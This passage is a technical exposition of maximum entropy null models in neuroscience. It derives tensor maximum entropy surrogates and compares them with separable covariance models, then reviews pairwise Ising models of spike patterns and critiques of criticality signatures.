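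The principle goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, and Loaiza-Ganem, Gao and Cunningham (2017), in *Maximum Entropy Flow Networks*, call it both celebrated and controversial. One doubt is why anyone should pick the model with the largest entropy from the many that satisfy the constraints. *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity* (2016) tested this choice on recorded spike patterns by comparing the maximum entropy model with random models that met the same constraints. The maximum entropy model was generally closer to the true distribution, and almost always so in groups of as few as eight neurons. The neurons tended to be strongly correlated in the cases where it did not beat the random models. These results concern how well a model describes real activity. A null model does not have to do that, but it does have to leave out whatever the analyst did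 not put in, which the identity above guarantees.

### Deriving the distribution

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging a price for each violated constraint. Here every covariance constraint gets a symmetric matrix of multipliers: $\Lambda_T$ for times, $\Lambda_N$ for neurons and $\Lambda_C$ for conditions. A single number $\nu$ handles the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(X)$ to zero gives

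$$-\log p(X) - 1 - \nu - \mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_T\hat\Sigma_T(X) - \mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_N\hat\Sigma_N(X) - \mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_C\hat\Sigma_C(X) = 0,$$

and so

$$p(X) \propto \exp\{-\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_T\hat\Sigma_T(X) - \mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_N\hat\Sigma_N(X) - \mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda_C\hat\Sigma_C(X)\}.$$

The constraints on the means would add linear terms to the exponent, but the multipliers on those terms are zero because the density without them is already symmetric about zero and so meets the constraints.

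Every entry of the three covariance matrices is a sum of products of two tensor entries. The exponent is therefore quadratic in $X$, which makes $p$ a Gaussian. Stacking the tensor into one long vector $x$ of $TNC$ numbers gives $p \propto \exp(-\tfrac12 x^\top P x)$ with

$$P = 2\,(\Lambda_T\otimes I\otimes I + I\otimes\Lambda_N\otimes I + I\otimes I\otimes\Lambda_C).$$

$\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a larger matrix by multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. $P$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the expression in brackets is a Kronecker sum.

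This form makes the eigenvectors easy to find. Take an eigenvector $q_i$ of $\Lambda_T$, an eigenvector $r_j$ of $\Lambda_N$ and an eigenvector $s_k$ of $\Lambda_C$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_T(i)$, $\lambda_N(j)$ and $\lambda_C(k)$. Together they define a pattern over the whole tensor, with entries $q_i(t)\,r_j(n)\,s_k(c)$: one time course, one weighting of the neurons and one profile across conditions. Multiplying this pattern by $P$ returns the same pattern, scaled by $2(\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k))$. The covariance matrix is the inverse of $P$, so the pattern has variance

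$$v_{ijk} = \frac{1}{2\,(\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k))}.$$

The patterns vary independently of one another. Adding up the variances of all patterns that share the time course $q_i$ gives the expected variance along $q_i$, which is an eigenvalue of the expected $\hat\Sigma_T$. To satisfy the constraint, the $q_i$ must be the eigenvectors of the recording's own $\Sigma_T$, and the sums must equal its eigenvalues $e_T(i)$. The same argument applies to neurons and conditions, so the multipliers have to solve

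$$e_T(i) = \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}\frac{1}{\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k)}, \qquad e_N(j) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k)},$$

$$e_C(k) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k)}.$$

These equations have no general closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them reliably because they mark the minimum of a convex function,

$$F(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_T(i)\,e_T(i) + \sum_j \lambda_N(j)\,e_N(j) + \sum_k \lambda_C(k)\,e_C(k) - \tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\log\big(\lambda_T(i)+\lambda_N(j)+\lambda_C(k)\big).$$

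Setting each derivative of $F$ to zero recovers the equations. Because $F$ is convex, any local minimum is also a global minimum, so the search cannot get stuck in a worse one.

The reaching example, with 20 times, 118 neurons and 27 conditions, has 165 multipliers. The variances depend only on sums of these multipliers, so adding a constant to every $\lambda_T$ and subtracting it from every $\lambda_N$ has no effect, and neither does the same shift between $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_C$. That leaves 163 free parameters. There are also only 163 independent equations, because each of the three sets of eigenvalues must add up to the total variance of the data.

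A covariance matrix can also have eigenvalues of exactly zero. The recordings in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* contain 2,343 neurons but only 16 sounds, with 35 time points in each response, so their $\Sigma_N$ can have at most 16 × 35 = 560 nonzero eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue would require an infinite multiplier, so a program has to handle the corresponding eigenvectors separately and give them no variance.

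### A case with two times, two neurons and two conditions

Suppose the multipliers are $\lambda_T = (1, 2)$, $\lambda_N = (1, 3)$ and $\lambda_C = (1, 2)$. The table gives the variances of the eight patterns. For example, the first has variance $1/(2(1+1+1)) = 1/6$.

| Time course | Neuron weighting | Variance with condition profile 1 | Variance with condition profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
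| 1 | 2 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 1/14 = 0.071 |

The top two rows share time course 1 and add up to 0.475, and the bottom two add up to 0.380, so $e_T = (0.475, 0.380)$. Grouping the rows by neuron weighting gives $e_N = (0.517, 0.338)$, and adding up each column gives $e_C = (0.475, 0.380)$. All three pairs sum to 0.855, as they must. A larger multiplier means a smaller variance. For example, the second neuron weighting has the largest multiplier, 3, and the smallest eigenvalue.

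Changing $\lambda_T$ to $(2, 3)$ and $\lambda_C$ to $(0, 1)$ leaves every entry of the table unchanged. An individual multiplier can be zero, as here, or even negative, as long as the sums are positive.

A real analysis runs in the other direction. The analyst computes the eigenvalues from the recording and searches for multipliers that reproduce them.

### Drawing the surrogates

A dataset with 100 time points, 100 neurons and 100 conditions has a million entries, so its covariance matrix is a million by a million. Storing that matrix in double precision would take 8 terabytes, and sampling from a Gaussian in the usual way, by first factorising the matrix, would take more than $10^{17}$ operations. TME avoids building the matrix because its eigenvectors can be constructed from three 100 by 100 matrices and its eigenvalues fit in a table of a million numbers. Generating a surrogate takes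 four steps.

1. Draw an independent standard normal number $z_{ijk}$ for each pattern.
2. Multiply it by the pattern's standard deviation, $\sqrt{v_{ijk}}$.
3. Add up the patterns: $x_{tnc} = \sum_{i,j,k} q_i(t)\,r_j(n)\,s_k(c)\,\sqrt{v_{ijk}}\,z_{ijk}$.
4. Add the marginal means of the recording.

A program can do step 3 across times first, then across neurons, then across conditions. This takes about 300 million multiplications, or about a second on a laptop.

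Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe two obstacles in most maximum entropy problems. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 takes a lot of computation, and it is almost never possible to draw independent samples, even from a known solution. TME avoids both obstacles because its constraints on means and covariances lead to a Gaussian distribution. Constraints on higher-order statistics, such as products of three neurons' rates, would not lead to one.

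Dropping constraints gives the simpler surrogate types. If only $\Sigma_T$ and the time means remain, the equations have an explicit solution, $v_{ijk} = e_T(i)/(NC)$, and every neuron in every condition is an independent curve with the recording's smoothness. If $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_N$ remain, the variances do not depend on $k$, so each condition is an independent draw of the whole population's response. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* used 1,000 surrogates of this kind to represent a population that had the recording's correlations between neurons and over time but did not encode the task variables.

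### The separable alternative

A more common model for data with several directions multiplies the covariances together. In the present notation, this separable covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = \frac{1}{S^2}\,\Sigma_T\otimes\Sigma_N\otimes\Sigma_C,$$

where $S$ is the total variance of the data. It satisfies all of TME's constraints, since summing over any two directions gives back the covariance of the remaining one. It is also simpler, as it has no equations to solve. Its patterns are the same as TME's, with variances $e_T(i)\,e_N(j)\,e_C(k)/S^2$.

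But the separable model has lower entropy, so it contains structure that the constraints don't require. In the small example above, the difference is slight, with the separable model giving the first pattern a variance of 0.160 instead of 0.167. The gap grows when a few patterns dominate, as they usually do in neural data because of smoothness and correlation. Suppose there are again two time courses, two neuron weightings and two condition profiles, and that each pair has a strong member with 90% of the variance and a weak one with 10%.

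| Pattern | How many | Share of variance, TME | Share of variance, separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in all three directions | 1 | 0.794 | 0.729 |
| Weak in one direction | 3 | 0.042 each | 0.081 each |
| Weak in two directions | 3 | 0.022 each | 0.009 each |
| Weak in all three directions | 1 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The separable model multiplies three factors of 0.1, which gives the weakest pattern a variance of only 0.001. TME gives that pattern about 15 times as much variance and has 1.7 nats more entropy than the separable model.

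The two models also differ in how smooth they make each readout. In the separable model, every readout of the population is equally smooth, because the ratio between the strong and the weak time course is always 9 to 1. Under TME, the ratio is 13 to 1 for the strong neuron weighting and less than 2 to 1 for the weak one, so low-variance readouts are rougher than high-variance ones. This is a sensible default if the low-variance readouts are mostly noise. An analyst who used separable surrogates could reject the null hypothesis merely because the real readouts differ in smoothness.

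Statisticians have also studied these two models as a way to find which variables depend directly on each other. In a Gaussian, two entries are directly linked if they remain correlated once all other entries are known, and the precision matrix has a nonzero entry for each linked pair. The Kronecker sum only links entries that differ in a single index. The activity of neuron 1 at 100 ms can have a direct link to neuron 2 at 100 ms, or to neuron 1 at 110 ms, but not to neuron 2 at 110 ms. In *Tensor Graphical Lasso (TeraLasso)*, Greenewald, Zhou and Hero (2017) counted the links for a grid of 4 by 4 by 2 entries in which neighbours along each axis depend on each other. The Kronecker sum gives 64 links and the Kronecker product gives 184.

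Greenewald and colleagues propose the Kronecker sum for weather records and suggest it for neural recordings made over many trials and stimuli. They cite earlier findings that the separable structure is often too restrictive and inaccurate in applications. Their estimator adds a penalty that pushes weak links to zero, which TME does not need. Without the penalty, and with a single tensor as data, their estimator minimises the same function $F$ as TME, up to constants. TME's distribution is therefore also the maximum-likelihood Gaussian of its kind for the recording. According to *Kronecker-structured Covariance Models for Multiway Data* (2022), the Kronecker sum also has a computational advantage, because fitting it is a convex problem and fitting the product model is not.

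### What the surrogates lack

The most important omission is any interaction between the directions of the tensor. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, which used TME as a control, points out that rotational dynamics depend on such interactions and that the surrogates do not preserve them. The formula for the patterns shows what this means for two neurons $n$ and $n'$ at two times $t$ and $t'$. For centred surrogates,

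$$\mathbb{E}[x_{tnc}\,x_{t'n'c}] = \mathbb{E}[x_{t'nc}\,x_{tn'c}].$$

Under the TME distribution, the correlation between one neuron's activity now and another's activity later is the same whichever neuron comes first, so on average neither neuron leads the other. A rotation breaks this symmetry. If neuron 1 follows $\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ and neuron 2 follows $\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$, with starting phases $\varphi$ spread evenly over conditions, the average product of neuron 1 at $t$ and neuron 2 at $t'$ is $\tfrac12\sin\omega(t'-t)$, which changes sign when the two times are swapped. In a TME surrogate, one neuron can lead another only by chance, and the null distribution shows how much apparent rotation these chance leads produce.

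TME surrogates also don't preserve individual neurons' preferences. They preserve how similar the conditions are to one another across the population, and the average rate in each condition. Before the means are added back, a surrogate is exactly as probable as its negative, in which every neuron prefers what it had avoided. A neuron that fired most for leftward reaches in the recording may therefore prefer any direction in a surrogate. Some descriptions of the method suggest otherwise. For example, *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* describes its surrogates as preserving the stimulus tuning of single neurons.

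*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, by contrast, describes the surrogates as preserving tuning but not its correlation across time. This overstates the loss. The surrogates retain temporal smoothness through $\Sigma_T$, so a surrogate neuron's tuning at 100 ms resembles its tuning at 110 ms. They lose any more specific connection between time and tuning, such as a population signaling the stimulus early in the trial and the choice late.

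The surrogates' Gaussian shape also differs from real activity. A neuron that responds to only one of 27 reaches has a kurtosis across conditions of about 25, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare extreme values. A statistic that is higher for such selective responses would separate the recording from its surrogates even if the population had no collective structure.

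A Gaussian also permits negative firing rates. If a neuron's rate at some time and condition has a mean of 5 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 5 across surrogates, 16% of its surrogate rates there will fall below zero. This is harmless in many analyses. The auditory cortex study first subtracted each neuron's baseline activity, and the orbitofrontal study standardised each neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their data already contained negative values. Negative rates are a problem when the statistic takes a logarithm of the rates or treats them as counts. Replacing them with zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because it raises the means and changes the covariances.

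If the original problem also requires that rates cannot be negative, the solution is a Gaussian cut off at zero, which is hard to sample from in thousands of dimensions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, including Cunningham, developed a general tool for such problems. They pass normally distributed random numbers through a chain of invertible functions and train the functions to maximize the output's entropy while meeting the constraints. Because each function is invertible, the output's density, and hence its entropy, is easy to compute. A fixed last function keeps the output within the permitted range. In a test on a distribution over proportions that add up to 1, the trained network closely matched the known exact answer. They also applied the tool to option prices and image textures. For firing rates, an exponential as the last function would keep every value positive, but each recording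 would need its own trained network.

### TME compared with the corrected shuffle

The two methods aim at the same primary features and make different compromises.

| | Corrected Fisher randomization | TME |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal means | Exact in every surrogate | Exact on average |
| Covariances | Close in every surrogate, with some remaining error | Exact on average; each surrogate deviates |
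| Source of randomness | Shuffled conditions | Fresh random numbers |
| Unintended structure | May carry over from the recorded curves | None beyond the constraints |
| Work for the reaching example | A search over 13,924 weights for each surrogate | One search over 165 multipliers, then quick draws |

How far a single TME surrogate strays from its targets depends on how many patterns share the variance. For the total variance, the typical deviation relative to the target is

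$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_{ijk} v_{ijk}\big)^2}{\sum_{ijk} v_{ijk}^2},$$

where $D$ is an effective number of patterns. In the example with eight patterns, $D$ is 7.5 and the deviation is 52%. If all 63,720 patterns of the reaching example had equal variance, it would be 0.6%. Real variance is far more concentrated, and with an effective 200 patterns the deviation is 10%. The summary statistic should therefore be a relative one, such as $R^2$ or a share of variance, which does not change when the whole dataset grows or shrinks. With an absolute measure, part of the null distribution's width would come from random changes in overall scale.

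The corrected shuffle controls these deviations better, but its optimization only matches covariances and has no term that rewards variety. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a network to satisfy the constraints without an entropy term, it produced samples that were needlessly similar to one another. The random shuffle protects the corrected method from an equally narrow result, but nothing guarantees that its surrogates are as varied as the constraints allow. If surrogates are too similar, the null distribution is too narrow and ordinary data look exceptional.

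The corrected shuffle also has the problems of the Gaussian. It can produce negative firing rates because its weights can be negative, and adding up many shuffled curves makes their distribution more Gaussian. TME is the better choice for most purposes because it is faster and its null hypothesis is explicit. Running both is still worthwhile for an important claim, since TME cannot carry over incidental features of the recorded curves and the corrected shuffle does not draw its values from a Gaussian.

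The test is weaker when there are few signals. The feedback-controller study compared rotations in neural activity with rotations in muscle and movement signals, of which it had far fewer. When it reduced the neural population to the same number of signals, rotations that had been significant under TME no longer were. For this comparison, the study therefore replaced surrogates with 1,000 random subsets of neurons, each the same size as the set of muscle and movement signals. A nonsignificant result from few signals is thus poor evidence that the primary features explain the structure.

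### Software and use

Elsayed and Cunningham released TME as MATLAB code, which the feedback-controller study and the study of sensorimotor decisions used. The study of duration coding drew its surrogates with a second package, rand_tensor. PyPI hosts *Python implementation of the Tensor Maximum Entropy (TME)*, which takes a data tensor and a choice of time window.

The study of sensorimotor decisions tested whether a principal component followed the evidence an animal had seen. For the real data and for each surrogate, it computed ten components, correlated each with the evidence and kept the highest absolute correlation, so real and surrogate data had the same advantage from picking the best of ten. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used TME surrogates as a lower bound. It aligned population activity between animals, then ran the same alignment on surrogate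 data to measure how much similarity would result from the covariances alone.

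## Maximum entropy models of spike patterns

Averaging over trials hides which neurons fire together at a given moment. To see these patterns, researchers record many neurons at once, divide time into bins of about 20 ms and note which neurons spiked in each bin. Each bin becomes a string of zeros and ones, where $\sigma_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ spiked and 0 if it was silent. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns and 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$, so researchers can estimate the probability of every pattern by counting only when the group is small. Maximum entropy models instead calculate the probabilities from a few measured averages, on the same principle as TME.

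### The independent and pairwise models

The independent model takes only the firing rates as given. If neuron $i$ spikes in a fraction $p_i$ of bins, the model is

$$P_1(\sigma) = \prod_i p_i^{\sigma_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\sigma_i}.$$

The pairwise model also matches how often each pair of neurons spikes in the same bin. Maximising the entropy under these constraints gives

$$P_2(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\sigma_i + \sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big),$$

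where $h_i$ sets how readily neuron $i$ spikes, $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between two neurons, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this the Ising model and use it to describe magnets. A coupling is a statistical quantity and need not correspond to a synapse.

To fit the model, a program starts from a guess, computes the model's averages and nudges each parameter towards the data:

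$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \eta\,\big(\langle\sigma_i\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle\sigma_i\rangle_{\text{model}}\big), \qquad J_{ij} \leftarrow J_{ij} + \eta\,\big(\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The angle brackets denote averages over bins, and $\eta$ is a small step size. As with TME, there is only one solution. For up to about 20 neurons, the program can sum over all patterns. For larger groups, it estimates the averages by Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random patterns from the current model. A model of 100 neurons has 5,050 parameters.

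The pairwise model can fit any two neurons perfectly, so testing it requires at least three. Suppose each of three neurons spikes in 2% of 20 ms bins and each pair spikes together in 0.08%, twice the rate expected by chance. The correlation coefficient of each pair is then only 0.02. The independent model predicts that all three will spike together once in 125,000 bins, or every 42 minutes. The pairwise model predicts once in about 16,500 bins, or every five and a half minutes. The weak pair correlations raise the predicted rate of triple coincidences more than sevenfold, even though the model has no term for triplets.

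### Ten cells in the retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) applied these models to ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. They recorded 40 of these cells in a salamander retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. Ten of the cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, whereas the independent model predicted that this would happen once every three weeks, even though 90% of the pairwise correlation coefficients lay between −0.02 and 0.1, which seems close to independence.

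The pairwise model removed most of this discrepancy. In a typical group of 10 cells, it predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. To measure the fit across all patterns, Schneidman and colleagues compared three entropies: $S_1$ for the independent model, $S_2$ for the pairwise model and $S_N$ for the recorded patterns. Correlations of any kind make patterns more predictable, which lowers their entropy. The total drop, $I_N = S_1 - S_N$, is called the multi-information, and pairwise correlations account for $I_2 = S_1 - S_2$ of it. If the entropies were 2.00, 1.82 and 1.80 bits, the captured share $I_2/I_N$ would be 0.18/0.20, or 90%. The measured share averaged about 90% over 250 groups, and results were similar for guinea pig retina and for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

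In the tensor tests, researchers usually hope that the recording will differ from its surrogates, whereas here the finding is that the pairwise null model fits well. The independent model fails badly, which establishes that the cells act collectively. The pairwise model's good fit then suggests that this collective activity needs no special interactions among three or more cells.

Schneidman and colleagues also tested a null model in which each cell responds to the film independently of the others. It captured less of the multi-information than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, even though it had about 10,000 parameters and the pairwise model had only 55. Shared responses to the film were therefore not enough to explain the correlations.

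### From small groups to large ones

The main objection is that almost any small group of rarely spiking neurons would pass this test. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, worked out how the fit depends on the number of neurons $N$, the average firing rate $\bar\nu$ and the bin width $\delta t$. When spikes are rare, the total correlation comes mostly from pairs and grows as $(N\bar\nu\,\delta t)^2$. The part that the pairwise model misses begins with triplets and grows as $(N\bar\nu\,\delta t)^3$. The share it misses is the ratio of the two,

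$$1 - \frac{I_2}{I_N} \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}\,(N-2)\,\bar\nu\,\delta t,$$

where the two $g$ factors depend on the strength of the correlations but not on $N$. This share is small whenever $N\bar\nu\,\delta t$ is much less than 1, whatever the true distribution. A good fit in this regime therefore carries no information about larger populations, which requires groups well above the crossover size $1/(\bar\nu\,\delta t)$.

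Roudi and colleagues estimated $N\bar\nu\,\delta t$ at about 0.35 for the retinal study, so groups of 10 were about a third of the crossover size, near the edge of the regime. In their simulations with a similar spike probability per bin, the formula was already inaccurate for small groups. Narrower bins make the pairwise model look even better, but they also make neighbouring bins more alike, and the model treats each bin as independent of the one before.

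The objection is strongest against the claims about larger networks. Schneidman and colleagues noted that the multi-information grew roughly as $N^2$ while the independent entropy grew as $N$. If these trends continued, the two would be equal at about 200 cells, and the network would have no entropy left. They did not expect the entropy to reach zero, but they did expect very strong order. However, the same trends imply that the total entropy falls beyond about 100 cells, which is impossible because adding a neuron cannot lower the entropy of a group.

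Pairwise correlations are not quite sufficient to describe large groups of retinal cells, but the model needs only a small correction. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) fitted the pairwise model to recordings of up to 120 salamander ganglion cells. At 40 cells, it began to mispredict how often many cells spike together. At 100, its prediction of how often all the cells are silent was off by a factor of nearly three, compared with about twenty for the independent model. Tkačik and colleagues then added a term $V(K)$ to the exponent, where $K$ is the number of cells spiking in the bin, so that the model also matched the distribution of $K$. This "K-pairwise" model needs only about 100 more parameters for 100 cells, and it halved the error in predicted triplet correlations.

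The pairwise model also did well in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2016) fitted the model to the activity of 78 neurons in mice running along a virtual track. The model accurately predicted each neuron's activity from the state of the others, whether or not the neuron signalled the animal's position.

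*The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) reports less favourable results from recordings in four sensory and motor areas of rat cortex. The share of the multi-information that the pairwise model captured was close to 1 only in very small groups of neurons. It was sometimes as low as 0.6 at 20 neurons, fell to about 0.2 near 40 and then levelled off. But how well a null model performs depends on the summary statistic, since even in groups of 30 and 50 neurons where the captured share was low, the same model could still predict well how many neurons spiked together.

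The figure of 0.2 calls for caution because Olsen and colleagues estimated the entropy of the data from the frequencies of observed patterns. Such an estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of bins, which is about 13 nats for their 450,000 bins. Their estimate stopped rising at around 40 neurons, while the entropies of both models kept growing. They report that the limited amount of data did not substantially affect the results, but such a limit would lower the captured share in large groups, so the decline up to 20 neurons is more reliable evidence.

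Even a pairwise model's good fit to a large group of neurons might not be specific to the brain. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) examined random networks with strong higher-order interactions and found that pairwise models approximated them surprisingly well. Good fits may therefore be common both when neurons rarely spike and when they are strongly coupled.

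### Random rivals and a spurious second mode

Matching firing rates and pair correlations does not guarantee a good fit. *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity* tested random models that matched both in the same retinal recordings that Schneidman and colleagues had used. These models generally fit worse than the maximum entropy model, typically because they predicted too many triple coincidences, which are rare in the retina. They were therefore a fairly weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't answer the objection about larger populations.

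In large populations, the least structured model can also be unrealistic. Rostami, Porta Mana and Helias (2016), in *Pairwise maximum-entropy models and their Glauber dynamics*, fitted the pairwise model to 159 neurons from the motor cortex of a macaque. The fitted distribution had one peak at the usual low activity and a spurious second peak at much higher activity. For some population sizes, 90% of the neurons were active within a few milliseconds at the second peak.

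A simplified model in which all neurons are alike shows where the second peak comes from. The probability that $K$ of $N$ neurons spike is then

$$P(K) \propto \binom{N}{K}\exp\Big(hK + \tfrac{1}{2}J K(K-1)\Big).$$

The binomial coefficient counts the patterns with $K$ spikes and is largest when $K$ is near $N/2$. A positive coupling $J$ adds a term that grows as $K^2$, because each active neuron makes all the others more likely to fire. For large $N$, the distribution of $K$ can have a second peak once $J$ exceeds roughly $4/N$. Rostami and colleagues calculate that two peaks are bound to appear in populations of 500 or more neurons if the average correlation is above 0.05.

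The fitting procedure can hide the problem because Monte Carlo sampling may stay near the low peak and never reach the high one. The fitted parameters then seem to match every constraint, but the result is not the maximum entropy distribution. If the sampler crosses between the peaks, the surrogate data contain long bouts of implausibly high activity. Rostami and colleagues removed the second peak by adding a small amount of inhibition that responds to the activity of the whole population.

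It is also unclear whether the constraints should describe the recorded neurons or the whole population, of which they are a small sample. Porta Mana, Rostami and colleagues (2018) show in *Maximum-entropy and representative samples of neuronal activity* that maximising entropy for the sample gives a different distribution from maximising it for the whole population and then deriving the sample's distribution. They favour the second method. The same constraints can therefore give more than one maximum entropy null for a recording.

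### Population rate as a control

These models can also serve as ordinary controls, as Savin and Tkačik proposed. For example, *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?* (Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues, 2014) compared simulated retinal circuits with pairwise "null" descriptions to measure how much higher-order structure the circuits produced. Spike patterns drawn from a fitted model have no order in time, so they cannot replace TME surrogates in a test of trajectories.

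One simple explanation for correlated spiking is that the whole population becomes more and less active together. Gardella, Marre and Mora (2016), in *A tractable method for describing complex couplings between neurons and population rate*, built three models around this idea and fitted them to 160 salamander ganglion cells. Here the population rate is $K$, the number of cells that spike in a bin. The minimal model preserves each cell's firing rate and the distribution of $K$. The linear-coupling model also preserves each cell's correlation with $K$,

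$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i(\alpha_i + \beta_K + \gamma_i K)\,\sigma_i\Big),$$

and the complete model preserves the full joint distribution of each cell and $K$. None of them specifies the correlation between any particular pair.

| Model | Parameters for 160 cells | Multi-information captured, 10 cells | Multi-information captured, 20 cells | Score for predicting pair correlations (1 is perfect) |
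|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 319 | 44% | 39% | 0.38 |
| Linear coupling | 478 | 65% | 53% | 0.53 |
| Complete | 25,441 | 68% | 56% | 0.54 |

Shared ups and downs in activity thus account for around 40% of the total correlation, and including each cell's coupling to the population raises this to more than half. The rest depends on which cells are involved. In the data, 28% of the pair correlations were negative, compared with none in the minimal model and fewer than 8% in the other two.

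The complete model adds little to these scores. However, 85 of the 160 cells had a preferred population rate, at which they were more likely to fire than at slightly lower or higher rates, and the linear-coupling model failed to predict such a peak in 47 of them.

These models are also quick to fit, because $Z$ can be computed without summing over all $2^N$ patterns. The patterns with $K$ spikes contribute to $Z$ the coefficient of $X^K$ in the polynomial $\prod_i(1+Xe^{h_{iK}})$, where $h_{iK}$ is the bracket in the formula above. Gardella and colleagues fitted the complete model in 7 seconds. The linear-coupling model is equivalent to an earlier shuffle that rearranged spikes while preserving the same three statistics, but the model also gives the probability of any pattern.

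### Criticality as an expected byproduct

Maximum entropy models also led to the claim that neural populations keep themselves at a critical point. In physics, a critical point is a boundary between phases, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Few parameter settings are critical, so a brain that stayed at one would presumably have a mechanism to keep it there. The claim rests largely on two signatures of criticality, but simpler models reproduce both.

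The first signature is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of a pattern is inversely proportional to its rank: the second most common pattern is half as frequent as the first, and so on. Schwab (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, showed that the law arises without any tuning when an unobserved variable affects the whole system. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, gave a simpler and more general explanation. Define the energy of a pattern as $E = -\log P$, so that rare patterns have high energy. The rank $r$ of a pattern with energy $E$ satisfies

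$$\log r(E) = E + \log P_S(E),$$

where $P_S$ is a smoothed version of the distribution of energies. Zipf's law holds exactly if $P_S$ is constant. It holds approximately if energies cover such a wide range that variations in $\log P_S$ hardly matter.

An unobserved variable can create that range. When the variable is fixed, most observations have similar energies and Zipf's law fails, but the typical energy shifts as the variable changes, so the mixture covers a wide range. For words, the variable is part of speech, which explains 58% of the variance in energy. There are few conjunctions, each common, and many nouns, each rare. Neither class obeys Zipf's law alone, but all words together do. For neural data, *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) identifies the unobserved variable as either the time since the stimulus began or the population's underlying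 firing rate.

The second signature is a heat capacity that grows with the size of the population. By analogy with physics, analysts introduce a temperature $T$ and compute

$$P_T(\sigma) \propto P(\sigma)^{1/T}, \qquad c(T) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\log P_T(\sigma)\big].$$

At $T=1$ the model describes the recorded activity. In retinal data, the peak in $c$ rises and moves closer to $T=1$ as the number of neurons increases, much as in a physical system at a critical point.

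An unobserved variable also explains this growth. Suppose neurons spike independently given a shared input that raises or lowers all their spike probabilities together. For any fixed input, the variance of the energy grows in proportion to $N$. Changes in the input shift the average energy by an amount proportional to $N$, which adds a variance proportional to $N^2$. The heat capacity therefore grows with $N$ even after division by $N$.

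Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of criticality arise from random subsampling in simple population models*, traced part of the effect to the analysis itself. Researchers obtain "populations" of different sizes by picking neurons at random from one recording. Random groups have the same average correlation $\rho$ whatever their size, and Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved that the heat capacity must then diverge, unless $\rho$ is zero. The number of spiking neurons behaves similarly. If all neurons have spike probability $p$, its variance is

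$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = N p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, the factor in square brackets is 1.4 for 20 neurons and 3.4 for 120. By contrast, in a physical material away from its critical point, larger blocks contain more pairs that are far apart and nearly uncorrelated, so the average correlation falls and the growth levels off.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues also simulated 316 unconnected retinal cells that responded to natural images and shared some noise. They repeated the published analysis on groups of 20 to 120 cells drawn from this population. The peak rose in proportion to group size and moved towards $T=1$, as in the real retina, although nothing in the simulation tuned it to a critical point. Stronger correlations made the signature more pronounced.

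Heat capacity can still be informative with a suitable comparison. *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* (2017) simulated a network in both a critical and a subcritical state, matching the average spike probability per bin to that of its recordings. In groups of 6 to 20 neurons, heat capacity per neuron grew significantly with group size only in the critical state. A claim of criticality therefore needs a noncritical model with similar rates and correlations. The same standard applies to *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (Chen, Randi and colleagues, 2018), which fitted pairwise models to up to 50 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and found the parameters close to a critical surface.

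## Components that smoothness alone produces

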